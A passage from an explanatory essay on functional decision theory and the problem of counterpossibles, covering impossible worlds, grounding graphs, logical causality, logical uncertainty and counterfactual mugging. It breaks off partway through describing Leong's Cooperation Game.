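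The online essay *Contaminated Worlds Theory* suggests that the agent could use these contradictions to decide what to do. If FDT recommends one-boxing, she can prove 0 = 1 from the supposition that it recommends two-boxing, but not from the supposition that it recommends one-boxing. She could discard every supposition that lets her prove 0 = 1 and follow the one that remains. The essay presents this as a speculation that probably won't work, partly because failing to find a proof that a supposition is consistent doesn't show that it is inconsistent. Even with a better proof search, the method would identify the function's actual output, however bad that output is. The agent in the earlier example takes $5 instead of $10, so the supposition that it takes the $10 is contradictory, and the method would select the $5.

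### Worlds that could not have been

One can keep the rule about similar worlds and add impossible worlds, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impossible Worlds* describes as ways things could not have been. In *Impossible Worlds*, Nolan (1997) argues that we can accept them without great metaphysical or logical difficulty, and uses them to interpret counterpossibles.

*Williamson on Counterpossibles* (Berto, French et al., 2018) repeats an example of Nolan's about the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who tried to square the circle, that is, to construct a square equal in area to a given circle with only a compass and a straightedge. Mathematicians later proved that this is impossible. The claim that sick children in the mountains of South America would have cared if Hobbes had secretly succeeded seems false, but vacuism makes it true. With impossible worlds, the claim can be false,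 because a world where Hobbes secretly succeeds and the children never hear of it is more like ours than one where they somehow care.

Similarly, there are impossible worlds in which the agent's function outputs two-boxing. In some of them, the predictor foresaw this and left box B empty, which preserves the connection between a function and a good model of it. In others, the predictor's model of the function still yielded one-boxing, as it actually did, so box B is full and every detail of the past matches our world. FDT requires that preserving the connection count for more than preserving the past. Lewis, who ordered possible worlds so that the past usually stays the same, would presumably give the past more weight.

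Impossible worlds therefore allow FDT's conditionals to be true and their rivals false, but they don't show that they are. Kocurek doubts that any single ordering works in every case. He suggests tailoring orderings to particular uses, or letting artificial agents learn which ones earn them the most utility in typical situations. That could produce successful agents, but if we choose an ordering because it makes one-boxers rich, we can't cite it as independent evidence that one-boxing is right.

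Many people who use impossible worlds also accept Nolan's Strangeness of Impossibility condition, on which every possible world is more similar to ours than any impossible world is. We then consider impossible worlds only when no possible world makes the supposition true, so conditionals about matches and the weather work as they did before.

### A graph with a node for a necessary fact

Another approach uses explanation instead of similarity. Some facts explain others without causing them, a relation philosophers call grounding. For example, the set whose only member is Socrates exists because Socrates exists, not the other way round. Comparing possible worlds doesn't show which explains which, since on the usual view every possible world that contains either Socrates or the set contains both.

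A graph can show the direction with an arrow from Socrates to the set. If we set the Socrates node to "doesn't exist", the set doesn't exist either. If we set only the node for the set to "doesn't exist", Socrates still exists, because no arrow leads from the set to him. We have then evaluated a counterpossible about Socrates existing without his set. Kocurek cites Jonathan Schaffer and Alastair Wilson among the philosophers who have extended causal graphs by adding nodes for facts that could not have been otherwise.

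FDT's graph already has such a node, *F*. We can imagine arrows leading into it from the function's definition and the rules of arithmetic. When the agent performs do(*F* = two-box), she cuts those arrows and follows the ones that lead out, so the prediction changes and box B is probably empty. The definition and the rules keep their usual values, and she reasons about the rest of the graph with ordinary logic, but she does not infer the value of *F* from them.

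Grounding gives FDT a reason to draw the arrow from *F* to the prediction, because a function's output plausibly explains what a correct model of that function displays. This reason fits the shared-function picture and the explanatory reading. Someone who thinks that "their function" merely summarizes how two agents match will deny that the output explains either agent's behaviour, so they won't draw the arrow. People have to settle that disagreement before the graph can make the conditional precise.

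### Changing what the words mean

In *Counterlogicals as Counterconventionals* (2021), Kocurek and Ethan Jerzak start from an ordinary conditional. In 2006, astronomers redefined "planet" to exclude bodies like Pluto that haven't cleared other objects from around their orbits. Someone who defends the change might say, "If Pluto were a planet, Ceres, Eris and many other objects would be planets too." The speaker means that a definition loose enough to include Pluto as it is would also include those objects, which is true. The conditional is false if we instead keep the new definition and imagine that Pluto had cleared its orbit, since that wouldn't affect Ceres.

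Kocurek and Jerzak argue that conditionals about logical impossibilities work in the same way. The Liar sentence says of itself that it isn't true. The conditional "If the Liar sentence were both true and not true ..." sounds false. They think this is because we reinterpret "not" and "and" according to a logic that tolerates some contradictions. If we insist on the classical meanings, the imagined situation makes no sense, and the conditional becomes trivially true. On their account, we imagine a possible world and describe it in words whose meanings have changed, so we don't need to imagine an impossible one.

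They apply this most confidently to logic, and say only that it may extend to mathematical examples such as "if Fermat's last theorem had failed". In a later paper, Kocurek recommends it for FDT. The agent would let "my function" stand for a function that actually outputs two-boxing.

Renaming things would not empty box B, so the agent must also imagine a different world. Kocurek and Jerzak allow this and note that some conditionals need it. For example, "If Pluto were a planet, astronomers would struggle to keep up with all the planets" requires both a looser definition of "planet" and busier astronomers. The agent might imagine a possible world where she and the predictor's model both compute a two-boxing function, and call that function by the name of her actual one. Box B would then probably be empty. But she could also use the name for a function that only she computes, while the predictor's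 model still outputs one-boxing, and then box B would be full.

The number of possible reinterpretations is a serious problem. *Contaminated Worlds Theory* gives five readings of the claim that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. On the first three, which leave arithmetic unchanged, the plus sign stands for subtraction, "1048" names another number, or the figure after the equals sign is in base 16. On the fourth, addition gives an unusual result for this one pair of numbers, so how we group the numbers in a sum can change the total. The fifth takes the claim literally, and subtracting equal amounts from both sides then gives the result that 0 is not equal to 0. "If FDT had recommended two-boxing" is ambiguous in similar ways. Kocurek replies that people consider only a few reasonable reinterpretations, and that context determines which. He acknowledges that the problem of counterpossibles remains to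 that extent.

The impossible-worlds account is the only one of the three that lets logic fail in the imagined situation. On this account, an argument is still valid if it preserves truth in every possible world, so classical logic remains correct. Kocurek and Jerzak also prove that their account and a general version of the impossible-worlds account make the same arguments valid in a simple language with "not", "and", "or", "necessarily" and "would". We therefore can't tell whether people are imagining a breakdown of logic or redescribing something possible just from which of these arguments they accept.

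### When A and not-A both get probability 1

FDT needs probabilities as well as true conditionals, and Schwarz worries that supposing an impossibility destroys them. Let T be the false statement that the agent's function outputs two-boxing.

1. She supposes T, so T gets probability 1.
2. She still gives probability 1 to basic arithmetic and to her function's definition. If she stopped being sure whether 0 = 1, she could hardly calculate anything.
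3. Those facts together entail not-T. Whatever follows from certainties must also be certain, so not-T gets probability 1.
4. But the probabilities of a statement and its negation must add up to 1, and here they add up to 2.

Kocurek gives a shorter version. If we suppose a contradiction, "A and not-A", it has probability 1. A conjunction is never more probable than either of its parts, so A has probability 1 and so does not-A.

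The worry affects a representation theorem that Yudkowsky and Soares use to support FDT. They borrow it from James Joyce, the defender of CDT. The theorem shows that an agent whose preferences meet certain conditions acts as if she maximized expected utility. It assumes that supposing something leaves an agent with coherent probabilities, so Schwarz doubts that it carries over to FDT.

Kocurek replies that the argument confuses two meanings of "not". The theorist who describes the agent states the probability axioms using the classical "not", but the agent may use the word differently. An intuitionist, for example, doesn't accept "A or not-A" as a general law, so she may give it a probability below 1 in her own sense of "not". In the theorist's sense, "A or not-A" still has probability 1.

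Kocurek therefore writes ¬A for the agent's negation of A and −A for the theorist's. One can picture the agent's probabilities as weights on imagined situations, each labelled with the sentences that the agent counts as true there. When she supposes "A and ¬A", all the weight goes to situations with both labels, so A and ¬A each have weight 1. But −A covers the situations without the label A, which have weight 0. The weights for A and −A add up to 1, so the agent's probabilities satisfy the axioms.

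This answers Schwarz's argument, since in step 3 the agent may become certain of ¬T while −T keeps probability 0. Kocurek has shown that the weights can be coherent, but not what they should be. If the agent keeps reasoning in her own language from T and ¬T by classical rules, she can still label every situation both "box B is full" and "box B is empty". She also has to stop using some of those rules while making the supposition, and Kocurek's reply doesn't specify which.

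Schwarz has another objection to borrowing Joyce's theorem, which distinguishing two kinds of negation doesn't answer. The theorem requires that when an agent supposes an act, she becomes certain that she performs it. Suppose that FDT recommends refusing to pay a blackmailer who is good at predicting refusals. The blackmailer then probably never makes a threat, so the agent probably never refuses to pay. Supposing that FDT recommends an act can thus make the act unlikely.

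### Whatever function the agent has

All of this matters only if the agent has to suppose something impossible, and Kocurek argues that most agents don't. If 4417 wins a lottery, the winning number could still have been even, because another number might have won, though 4417 itself could not have been even. "My decision function" is ambiguous in the same way. It may name *d*, the particular function the agent actually has, or it may mean whatever function she has, which differs from one possible world to another. On the first reading, "if my function had output two-boxing" is a counterpossible. On the second, it is an ordinary supposition about having been a different sort of agent.

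According to Kocurek, the ordinary supposition is arguably enough for FDT's standard verdicts. If the agent's function, whatever it was, had output two-boxing, a reliable predictor would probably have foreseen it. In the smoking case, a different output would not have made the lesion any more or less likely, so the agent may as well smoke. Kocurek adds a case in which Death has already written down where he will find you tomorrow, and you can spend either a pleasant evening in Damascus or an exhausting night fleeing to Aleppo. If your function, whatever it was, had output fleeing, Death would have written "Aleppo", so you should stay in Damascus.

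The ordinary supposition also suits people better, since hardly anyone knows which function describes how they decide. Someone who isn't sure that *d* is her decision function gains little from asking what would happen if *d* gave a different output.

Kocurek also states a condition under which the two readings coincide. Let *w* be whatever function the agent has, and read the double bar as "on the supposition that". For every act *a*:

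*P*(*w* = *d* ‖ *w* outputs *a*) = *P*(*w* = *d* ‖ *d* outputs *a*) = 1

Under the condition he calls Counterfactual Robustness, the agent remains certain that she has *d*, whichever of the two suppositions she makes. The readings then coincide.

1. Suppose that *w* outputs *a*. She is still certain that *w* is *d*, so she is certain that *d* outputs *a*.
2. Suppose instead that *d* outputs *a*. She is still certain that *w* is *d*, so she is certain that *w* outputs *a*.
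3. Each supposition makes her certain of the other. Given some modest assumptions about how supposition works, any further claim, such as that box B is full, is equally probable on both.

Kocurek thinks that few people meet this condition. Someone might meet it after years of therapy or a series of invasive brain scans, or because she is so convinced of a decision theory that she would do whatever it recommended. Artificial agents are a more plausible case, because a program may have access to its own source code, and FDT's developers had such agents in mind from the start.

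However, access to source code isn't quite enough. Someone who knows that 4417 won can still suppose that the winning number was even, and she will then conclude that a different number won. Similarly, a program may know that it runs *d* and still suppose that it ran something else. Counterfactual Robustness requires it to keep believing that it runs *d* even under that supposition. Schwarz notices that Yudkowsky and Soares make this assumption about agents who follow FDT, and complains that they don't explain why.

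His own proposal, "I am the kind of agent who chooses A", doesn't mention a function. The argument against FDT′ was that the predictor has already modelled the agent's real function. Whether his proposal escapes this argument depends on when, in the supposition, she became this kind of agent. Suppose a lecture could have converted her to two-boxing. If she imagines that she heard it last year, the predictor would have examined a two-boxer and probably left box B empty. If she imagines that she heard it on her way to the boxes, the predictor would have examined her while she was still a one-boxer, and would probably have filled box B.

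"I am the kind of agent who two-boxes" is true in both cases. To get FDT's answer, she has to suppose that she was that kind of agent before the prediction. Under Schwarz's proposal, the agent therefore doesn't have to suppose anything impossible and needs no special logic, but she still has to decide what to hold fixed. Like the source-code reading of FDT, the proposal also doesn't cover the twin whose program arose independently.

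### Whether causal theorists need impossible suppositions too

If CDT also relied on impossible suppositions, FDT's reliance on them would be no special objection to it. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that CDT does, because a causal theorist imagines that her act changes while her decision function behaves as before. Schwarz questions this. He thinks that when we ask what would happen if you took one box, we imagine that your decision function outputs one-boxing too. He says that Lewis's and Joyce's versions of CDT certainly don't involve impossible suppositions, and that Pearl's plausibly doesn't either.

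Schwarz's reply depends on distinguishing *d* from whatever function the agent has. If *d* outputs two-boxing, then a scenario in which *d* outputs one-boxing is impossible. But a causal theorist can instead imagine that she had a slightly different function, or that her brain briefly failed to follow the one she has. Both scenarios are possible.

Determinism makes the agent's position harder. If it is true, the laws of nature and the complete state of the world long ago together entail everything she does. As Brian Hedden has argued, if she had acted differently, either the past or the laws would have been different, although she can't cause either to be different. Each change is logically possible. But under causal decision theory she normally holds fixed whatever she can't causally affect, and if she holds both the past and the laws fixed while supposing a different act, she supposes a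 contradiction.

Fusco (2023), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, discusses a dilemma that Arif Ahmed and Adam Elga built on this fact. Let *L* be a set of deterministic laws that an agent strongly believes to be true. Let *H* be the statement that the distant past was such that, given *L*, she now raises her hand. She faces two problems:

- *A bet on the laws.* If she raises her hand, she wins a prize if *L* is true. If she keeps it down, she wins the same prize if *L* is false.
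- *A bet on the past.* She receives $1,000,000 if *H* is true, whatever she does, and an extra $1,000 if she keeps her hand down.

It seems obvious that she should raise her hand in the bet on the laws. In the bet on the past, CDT tells her to keep it down, because she can't affect *H*, and it would say the same if the extra payment were much smaller. Elga proves that no single way of supposing the two acts supports both choices, provided that contradictory combinations always get probability 0. The proof amounts to this chain:

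*P*(not-*L* ‖ down) ≥ *P*(*H* ‖ down) ≥ *P*(*H* ‖ up) ≥ *P*(*L* ‖ up)

If her hand stays down, *H* can be true only if *L* is false, which gives the inequality on the left. The middle inequality has to hold if she should keep her hand down for even the smallest extra payment. If she raises her hand, *L* can be true only if *H* is true, which gives the inequality on the right. But raising her hand in the bet on the laws is better only if *P*(*L* ‖ up) is greater than *P*(not-*L* ‖ down), and the three inequalities together rule that out.

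She could avoid this problem by giving some probability to *L* and *H* both being true while her hand stays down. CDT would then need impossible suppositions, as Yudkowsky and Soares claim. Fusco offers a solution that keeps those combinations at probability 0. She argues that an agent can begin both problems with the same beliefs and finish with different ones, because what the agent expects to do changes as she deliberates.

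Her example is an agent who lives in Hoboken, New Jersey, and can take a free bus to Secaucus. An excellent predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if she expected the agent to stay, or $15 in Secaucus if she expected the agent to go. The agent starts out 75% sure that the predictor expected her to stay. Staying therefore has an expected value of $7.50 and going only $3.75, so the agent stays and becomes surer that the predictor expected this. In a different problem, the predictor has put $20 in the agent's bank account if she expected the agent to stay, and there is $5 in Secaucus regardless. Going pays $5 more whatever the prediction was, so an agent who follows causal decision theory goes, and as she rides the bus she becomes surer that the predictor expected her to go.

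Fusco treats the laws of nature as a predictor of this kind. She argues that Elga's proof shows only that no single set of probabilities supports both choices at once. This is no objection if the agent's probabilities have changed by the time she settles on each choice. If the agent faced both problems together, their payoffs would combine into a new problem, and Fusco thinks CDT could accept either act in it.

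Yudkowsky and Soares are therefore right that a causal decision theorist who assumes determinism can't hold fixed everything she would like to. But she can always choose a consistent scenario by letting the past or the laws vary. A follower of FDT can do something similar as long as it is enough to suppose that she had a different function. When she has to suppose that *d* itself had a different output, as with the independent twin, there is no consistent scenario to choose, so FDT needs counterpossibles in a way that CDT doesn't.

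### What would follow if the conditionals were true

Suppose that one of the three accounts succeeds, so that "if *d* had output two-boxing, box B would be empty" is non-trivially true. Then the contents of the box depend on what *d* outputs, but what *d* outputs need not depend on anyone. Similarly, geometry doesn't depend on Hobbes, even though it is non-trivially true that the sick children wouldn't have cared if he had secretly squared the circle.

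A constructivist needs a conditional that runs in the other direction, such as "if she had reasoned differently, her function would have had a different output". If "her function" means whatever function she has, this may well be true, but only because she would have had a different function. If it means *d*, the conditional is false under Nolan's condition that possible worlds are always closer than impossible ones. She could have reasoned differently or never existed, so the closest worlds where either happens are possible worlds, and *d* outputs one-boxing in all possible worlds. In both cases *d* would still have output one-boxing, as a realist would say.

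Nolan's condition can be disputed, and as Kocurek notes, Counterfactual Robustness violates it. A robust agent supposes something possible, that whatever function she has outputs two-boxing, and ends up in an impossible scenario where *d* itself outputs two-boxing. She therefore can't use the argument about never existing to show that *d* is independent of her. But Counterfactual Robustness describes only what she stays certain of while she supposes something, so she can reason that way to reach a decision and still believe that *d* has the same output whatever anyone thinks.

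## Which other logical facts change with the decision

Suppose an agent's decision function outputs one-boxing, and she wants to know what would happen if it output two-boxing. Even with a satisfactory account of counterpossibles, she has to decide which other logical facts to change along with this one. The output of the predictor's model has to change, or she will conclude that two-boxing gets her $1,001,000. But 0.99 × $1,000,000 must still equal $990,000, or she can't work out what her options are worth.

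She can't use logic alone to decide where to stop, since every statement follows from a mathematical falsehood. A reader of *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (Nesov, 2009) asks what 13 × 3 would be if 3 × 3 were 8. Someone who does ordinary long multiplication writes down 8 for 3 × 3, puts a 3 in front of it for 1 × 3, and gets 38. Someone who works in binary multiplies only ones and zeros, so he never uses the product of 3 and 3 and still gets 39.

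An agent in a prisoner's dilemma has a similar problem. When she imagines her decision function returning "defect", she might imagine that only her exact copies defect, or that everyone who follows a logical decision theory does. If she also includes creatures who reasoned only a little like her, then in the scenario she imagines, early humans may have betrayed each other and died out, leaving no one to play the game.

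An agent can also choose badly if she lets too few logical facts change with her decision. In *Operationalizing FDT* (2026), Vivek Hebbar imagines that someone simulates a deterministic agent three times in identical circumstances, each time with a button she can press. She gets $1,000 if at least two of the copies press it and loses $1 if exactly one does. If she expects the others not to press and imagines only her own act changing, she doesn't press, to avoid losing $1. But the three copies always do the same thing, so pressing would get her $1,000 and could never lose her $1.

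### How far a change could spread

An agent cannot change facts about decision functions without also changing facts of ordinary arithmetic. This follows from a theorem of Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam, Julia Robinson and Yuri Matiyasevich, which answers David Hilbert's 1900 question of whether there is a general method for telling if a polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a solution in whole numbers.

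De Mol, Matiyasevich and colleagues (2025) explain the theorem in *Martin Davis*, a survey of Davis's work. A set of numbers is "listable" if some program can print all its members and nothing else. Davis conjectured that every listable set has a matching polynomial equation, which contains a parameter and has a solution exactly when the parameter is in the set. Matiyasevich completed the proof in 1970. For some listable sets, no program can always tell whether a number is in the set, so the general method Hilbert asked for doesn't exist.

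Bell (2026), in *An Undecidable Problem in Dynamics*, restates the result in terms of programs. There is one fixed polynomial, U, with ten variables. One of them is a number *a* that encodes a program together with its input, and the other nine are unknowns. The program eventually stops if and only if this equation has a solution in whole numbers from 0 upwards:

U(*a*, *x*₁, …, *x*₉) = 0

We can apply this to Newcomb's problem as follows.

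1. Write a program that runs the agent's decision function on Newcomb's problem, stops if the result is two-boxing, and otherwise runs for ever.
2. Let *a* be the number that encodes this program.
3. The agent's function then outputs two-boxing if and only if the equation has a solution.

The function actually outputs one-boxing, so the equation has no solution. Whichever nine numbers we try, the arithmetic gives something other than zero. If the agent supposes that her function outputs two-boxing and keeps the theorem, she has to suppose that some nine numbers solve the equation. Checking those numbers takes only finitely many additions and multiplications, so she also has to suppose that at least one of these has a different result, and she has no basis for choosing which.

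Logicians study versions of arithmetic with extra numbers larger than all the ordinary ones. The solution can't be one of these extra numbers, although that would leave ordinary sums unchanged. The function finishes after finitely many steps, so arithmetic proves what it outputs, and therefore that the equation has no solution. Whatever arithmetic proves also holds for the extra numbers.

*Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* argues that reasoning about an incoherent world eventually leads to a contradiction. The agent therefore has to ignore some of the logical connections between her function's output and other facts. She needs a reason to ignore the connection to the polynomial equation but keep the connection to the predictor.

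### Functions that are merely similar

Bentham's Bulldog thinks there is no fact about which connections to keep. He asks whether changing his algorithm would also change his brother's or an almost exact copy's, and sees nothing that could make one answer correct.

He makes an exception for an exact simulation. It computes the agent's own function, so supposing a different output for one means supposing it for the other. But most predictors presumably use an algorithm that only resembles the agent's. To evaluate two-boxing, the agent needs to know whether the predictor's algorithm would have output two-boxing if hers had. If there is no fact about this, FDT gives no advice in the usual version of Newcomb's problem. Bentham's Bulldog insists that the problem isn't limited to a few odd cases, because FDT evaluates every option this way.

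The agent could instead ask how much money she would expect to have if she learned that her algorithm two-boxes. He replies that this turns FDT into a form of EDT, under which she would one-box even if the predictor looked only at a gene that correlates with two-boxing.

The argument is strongest for algorithms that are vaguely alike, such as those of two brothers. An intermediate case between these and exact copies is an algorithm that differs from the agent's but provably gives the same answer in Newcomb's problem. The proof is a reason to change both outputs together, and nothing comparable connects the brothers' algorithms. Even exact copies don't remove the problem completely. An agent who faces her twin still needs ordinary arithmetic to stay the same when she changes their function's output, and the polynomial equation shows that she can't keep every other logical fact fixed. FDT therefore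 needs some order among logical facts in every case, though people would agree about most of it in the twins' case.

### Putting logical facts in order

We often treat one mathematical fact as depending on another. For example, we say that 17 is prime because no whole number except 1 and 17 divides it. If 2 divided 17, then 17 wouldn't be prime, but 2 + 2 would presumably still be 4. This suggests drawing an arrow from each fact to the facts that derive from it, with no cycles. An agent who changes one fact would then change only the facts that depend on it, directly or indirectly.

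This works only if we can define "derives from", and provability is not enough to define it. Given the theorem about polynomials, "my function outputs two-boxing" and "the equation has a solution" can each be proved from the other. Perhaps we tend to think the function comes first only because we constructed the equation from it.

Hebbar thinks the intuition reflects something real, which he calls logical causality. On his view, the fact that an agent's algorithm one-boxes causes the predictor to fill the box, and not the other way round. He also gives an arithmetical example, adapted here. Excluding the number 1, a power of 3 and a power of 5 differ by 2 in exactly two cases: 3 and 5, and 27 and 25. The fact that 27 − 25 = 2 is part of the reason there are two cases, but the number of cases doesn't help explain why 27 − 25 = 2.

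Given a graph of such relations, Hebbar asks what it means to intervene on a decision. In a causal graph, one can cut the arrows that lead into the act and then suppose that the act has a certain value. One can also forget everything downstream of the act before supposing its value. The two procedures give the same result, because everything downstream of a physical act is in the future, where the agent hasn't observed it yet. But in a logical graph, the agent may already have observed something downstream of her decision.

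This happens in Parfit's hitchhiker, a problem named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. An agent is stranded in the desert. A driver who is extremely good at predicting people will take her to town if and only if he predicts that she will pay him when they arrive. In Hebbar's version, being rescued is worth 1,000 and paying costs 1. Once in town, the agent has to decide whether to pay. The driver rescued her because he predicted that her algorithm would pay, so her being in town depends on the algorithm's output.

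Hebbar distinguishes four methods by whether she cuts the incoming arrows and whether she forgets what is downstream. The table gives her results, ignoring the tiny chance that the driver has misjudged her.

| Arrows into the decision | Facts downstream | Value of paying | Value of refusing | Does she pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut | Remembered | 999 | 1,000 | No |
| Cut | Forgotten | 999 | 0 | Yes |
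| Kept | Remembered | 999 | 1,000 | No |
| Kept | Forgotten | 999 | 0 | Yes |

If she remembers that she is in town, she counts the rescue as certain and saves 1 by refusing. If she forgets this, the rescue depends on her decision again and she pays. Keeping the arrows and remembering everything is the same as EDT. Hebbar notes that an agent who uses one of the remembering methods could still pay if she had committed to it in advance.

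Cutting the arrows makes no difference here, but it does in a variant of the termite letter. Early in life, an agent finds a proof that she will either die soon or burn $10, but not both. No arrow leads from burning the money to her death. If she cuts the incoming arrows, she gains nothing by burning the $10, so she keeps it. If she leaves them, burning it still implies that she won't die soon, so she burns it. Hebbar finds it unclear which method is better, although he cuts the arrows in his final version. He also doubts that anyone could prove this unless burning the money did logically affect whether she died.

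### Where the graph could come from

Hebbar would construct the graph by starting with an intuitive guess and testing it against which facts are evidence about which others. For example, suppose a rule computes each pattern in a grid of coloured cells from the one before. For someone who hasn't worked out the patterns, the first is evidence about the third. Once she knows the second, the first is no further evidence about the third. The first and third are conditionally independent given the second, as we would expect if the first affects the third only through the second. If the graph fails such a test, the agent should revise it.

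These tests require her to be uncertain about statements that logic settles. Bloom and Demski's *Logical Uncertainty* gives the example of the googolth digit of pi (a googol is 1 followed by a hundred zeros). The probability that this digit is odd is intuitively one half, although logic already settles whether it is. Yuan's *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (2016) opens with the same digit.

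Hebbar suggests three places to look for the relations of independence. The most obvious is the agent's own beliefs about logic. But if she already knows the facts, she can't learn anything new about one from another. She then has to return to a state of mind in which she didn't know them, or erase the arguments that convinced her. Hebbar doesn't propose a specific way to do this.

She could also use a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes more. By definition, no efficiently computable strategy for betting against its probabilities can win an unlimited amount while risking only a limited one. A logical inductor runs in numbered steps, so she could use its probabilities from a step before it had worked out her function's output. That step may be too early to be useful. According to *Conceptual Problems with UDT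 and Policy Selection*, logical induction guarantees almost nothing about the quality of the probabilities at early steps. If the inductor hasn't run long enough to predict her output, it may not have run long enough to identify the predictor's program as a model of her.

Hebbar's last suggestion is to count two facts as related if their shortest proofs share structure, so that the shortest proof of both is shorter than the two separate proofs combined. This definition doesn't require anyone to be ignorant of the facts. He would extend it to heuristic arguments, since we are often confident of a statement without a proof. One commenter asks about negative dependence, where one fact makes another less likely, but this has no counterpart under Hebbar's definition because having a proof of one statement never makes another harder to prove.

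Shared structure doesn't have a direction either. The agent's function multiplies 0.99 by $1,000,000 to compare the boxes, so a proof of its output may well include that multiplication. A proof of the output of the predictor's model may include a proof about her function. Her function's output then shares structure with both the multiplication and the prediction. She has to hold the multiplication fixed and change the prediction, so she needs to know that her output depends on the multiplication and that the prediction depends on her output.

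Conditional independence gives some information about which way the arrows run, but sometimes not enough. In FDT's graph for Newcomb's problem, arrows run from the function's output to the act and to the prediction, so the act and the prediction are independent given the output. They are also independent given the output in a graph where one arrow runs from the prediction to the output and another from the output to the act. The same probabilities can therefore fit both graphs, but changing the output changes the prediction only in the first, so the agent should one-box in the first and two-box in the second.

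Hebbar accepts that several graphs can fit the same probabilities, but he expects real graphs to be rich enough to settle most such questions. Adding a node shows how. Suppose the predictor occasionally writes "one-box" by mistake, whatever his model shows. If the prediction were upstream of the agent's function, these mistakes would make her function more likely to output one-boxing. They don't, so the arrow must run from the function to the prediction. This test relies on mistakes that are independent of the function, and it is less clear what could replace them when both facts are purely mathematical.

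### When the agent already knows the fact

In counterfactual mugging, Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives her $10,000 only if she would have paid on tails. Omega tells her it landed tails, so paying now costs her $100 and gets her nothing. Before the toss, however, a policy of paying was worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950.

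Nesov replaces the coin with the 10,000th decimal digit of pi. That digit is 8, so Omega tells the agent that it is even and asks for $100. Omega adds that it would have given her $10,000 if the digit had been odd, provided that she would pay in the even case. Nesov intends the example to undermine the intuition that a logical truth, unlike a coin toss, could not have turned out differently.

Omega needs a way to find out what an agent would do in a logically impossible case. The next digit, for example, is 5, so to decide whether to give her the $10,000, Omega has to work out whether she would pay if it were even. If Omega runs her program, the program calculates the digit, finds that it is odd and acts accordingly. An agent could exploit this by paying only when the digit is odd. She would get the $10,000 whenever the digit was odd and would never lose $100, because Omega asks for money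 only when it is even. If odd and even digits are equally likely, this policy is worth $5,000 on average.

Nesov's Omega therefore edits the program before running it. It removes the part that works out whether the digit is odd, puts the answer "no" in its place, and sees what the rest of the program does. An agent who pays only when the digit is odd now fails the test and gets nothing.

A commenter asks whether she should also pay if Omega uses the fact that 0 is even, and how Omega would work out what happens if 0 is odd. The commenter concludes that such questions have no objective answer, even for digits of pi, and that the result depends on Omega's programming. The question of what she would do if someone *told* her that the digit was odd does have an objective answer, because one can run her program with that input.

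Nesov replies that the two cases differ in degree. The program's information about the 10,000th digit all comes from one procedure, which Omega can easily replace. Much more of the program depends on whether 1 is even, so changing that would be much harder. This gives a rough ordering of logical facts, from isolated to pervasive, but the ordering depends on how the program is organized. Two programs that always give the same answers might store their arithmetic quite differently.

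The argument for paying even after one knows the digit appeals to what an agent's maker would want. In *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, an AI has to write a successor program that will face the mugging with the millionth digit of pi. The AI can't calculate the digit but its successor can, and the AI receives the winnings. Deciding whether the successor should pay if Omega asks amounts to deciding whether to accept a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. If the AI is willing to bet on digits of pi at all, it will accept and write a successor that pays despite knowing that the digit is even.

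*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* suggests that the successor should act on a "logical prior" inherited from makers who couldn't calculate the digit. The successor would still calculate the digit before accepting an ordinary bet on it.

One reply to the argument about successors is that the problem isn't well defined if the agent checks the digit herself. If the digit is odd, checking would have shown her that, so it makes no sense to ask what she would have done after verifying that it was even. One could suppose that she miscalculated, but that supposes a fault in her mind rather than a different fact about pi.

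Another commenter on Nesov's post uses such a fault to argue for paying. Since Omega runs edited versions of her program, an agent whose calculation gives "even" can't tell whether the digit is even or she is an edited version. She should therefore act as if she didn't know the digit, and pay. A realist can accept this argument because it doesn't require that the digit could have been odd.

An agent who follows Hebbar's version of FDT refuses to pay. The hitchhiker's being in town is downstream of her decision, so she forgets it. The digit of pi isn't downstream of whether the agent pays, so she still knows it and can see that paying would cost her $100 for nothing. Making her pay requires a separate rule that she choose by the beliefs she had before she did the calculation. An agent who follows that rule pays because she would have accepted the bet when she didn't know the answer, not because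 she treats the digit as something she controls.

### Whose order it is

If we use an agent's ignorance to order logical facts, the order can differ between agents. For example, someone who multiplies 7 by 13 starts with the factors and learns the product, while someone who factors 91 starts with the product and learns the factors.

People who work on logical decision theories call this kind of order "logical time". *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* describes a UDT agent as trying to decide before everyone else in logical time, so that other agents have to respond to its policy. This works in the game of chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. If one has already settled on driving straight, a driver who responds to that policy will swerve. But if both drivers are UDT agents, each tries to decide first, and they can't both succeed.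 Each also tries to settle its policy after as little thought as possible, which the essay calls "a race to make the most uninformed decision".

The same essay describes a case in which the order comes from the calculation itself. One can calculate round by round what two FairBots do, by treating a statement as "provable" in a round if it was true in every earlier round. Each FairBot then cooperates in the first round and keeps cooperating as long as the other has cooperated. Everyone who uses this method goes through the same rounds in the same order, whatever they knew beforehand.

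Shared proof structure also doesn't depend on what anybody knows. The length of a statement's shortest proof depends on the formal system, but within a given system it is the same for everyone. If a measure like this could also determine which of two facts depends on the other, two agents who disagreed about whether a prediction depended on a decision couldn't both be right. The order of dependence would itself be a logical fact, so a realist could accept it. It would also fit the explanatory reading.

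An order based on ignorance fits constructivism better. Two agents who started from different beliefs could disagree about whether a prediction depends on their decision, and both could be right. Which logical facts depend on which would then be partly a matter of how each agent had reasoned, but the facts themselves would not. The person who multiplied and the person who factored learned things in a different order, but both learned that 7 × 13 = 91.

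## The view that counterfactuals are made by agents

If the order among logical facts can depend on what an agent already knew, perhaps all her beliefs about what would happen if she chose otherwise can too. A claim of this kind is called a counterfactual, and so is the imagined scenario it describes. Some writers on decision theory hold that agents construct counterfactuals to help them decide, and that the world contains no separate facts for counterfactuals to match.

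The view that agents make counterfactuals is the closest decision theorists have come to constructivism. But it is about what would happen if a function had a different output, whereas constructivism is about the output the function actually has.

### The Cooperation Game

*Logical Counterfactuals & the Cooperation Game*, an essay by Chris Leong, describes two players who each choose A or B. Each gets 10 if both choose A, and otherwise neither gets anything. Player 1 will in fact choose A. Before Player 2 decides, someone tells her one of two things:

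- She will inevitably make the same choice as Player 1.
- Player 1 will definitely choose A.

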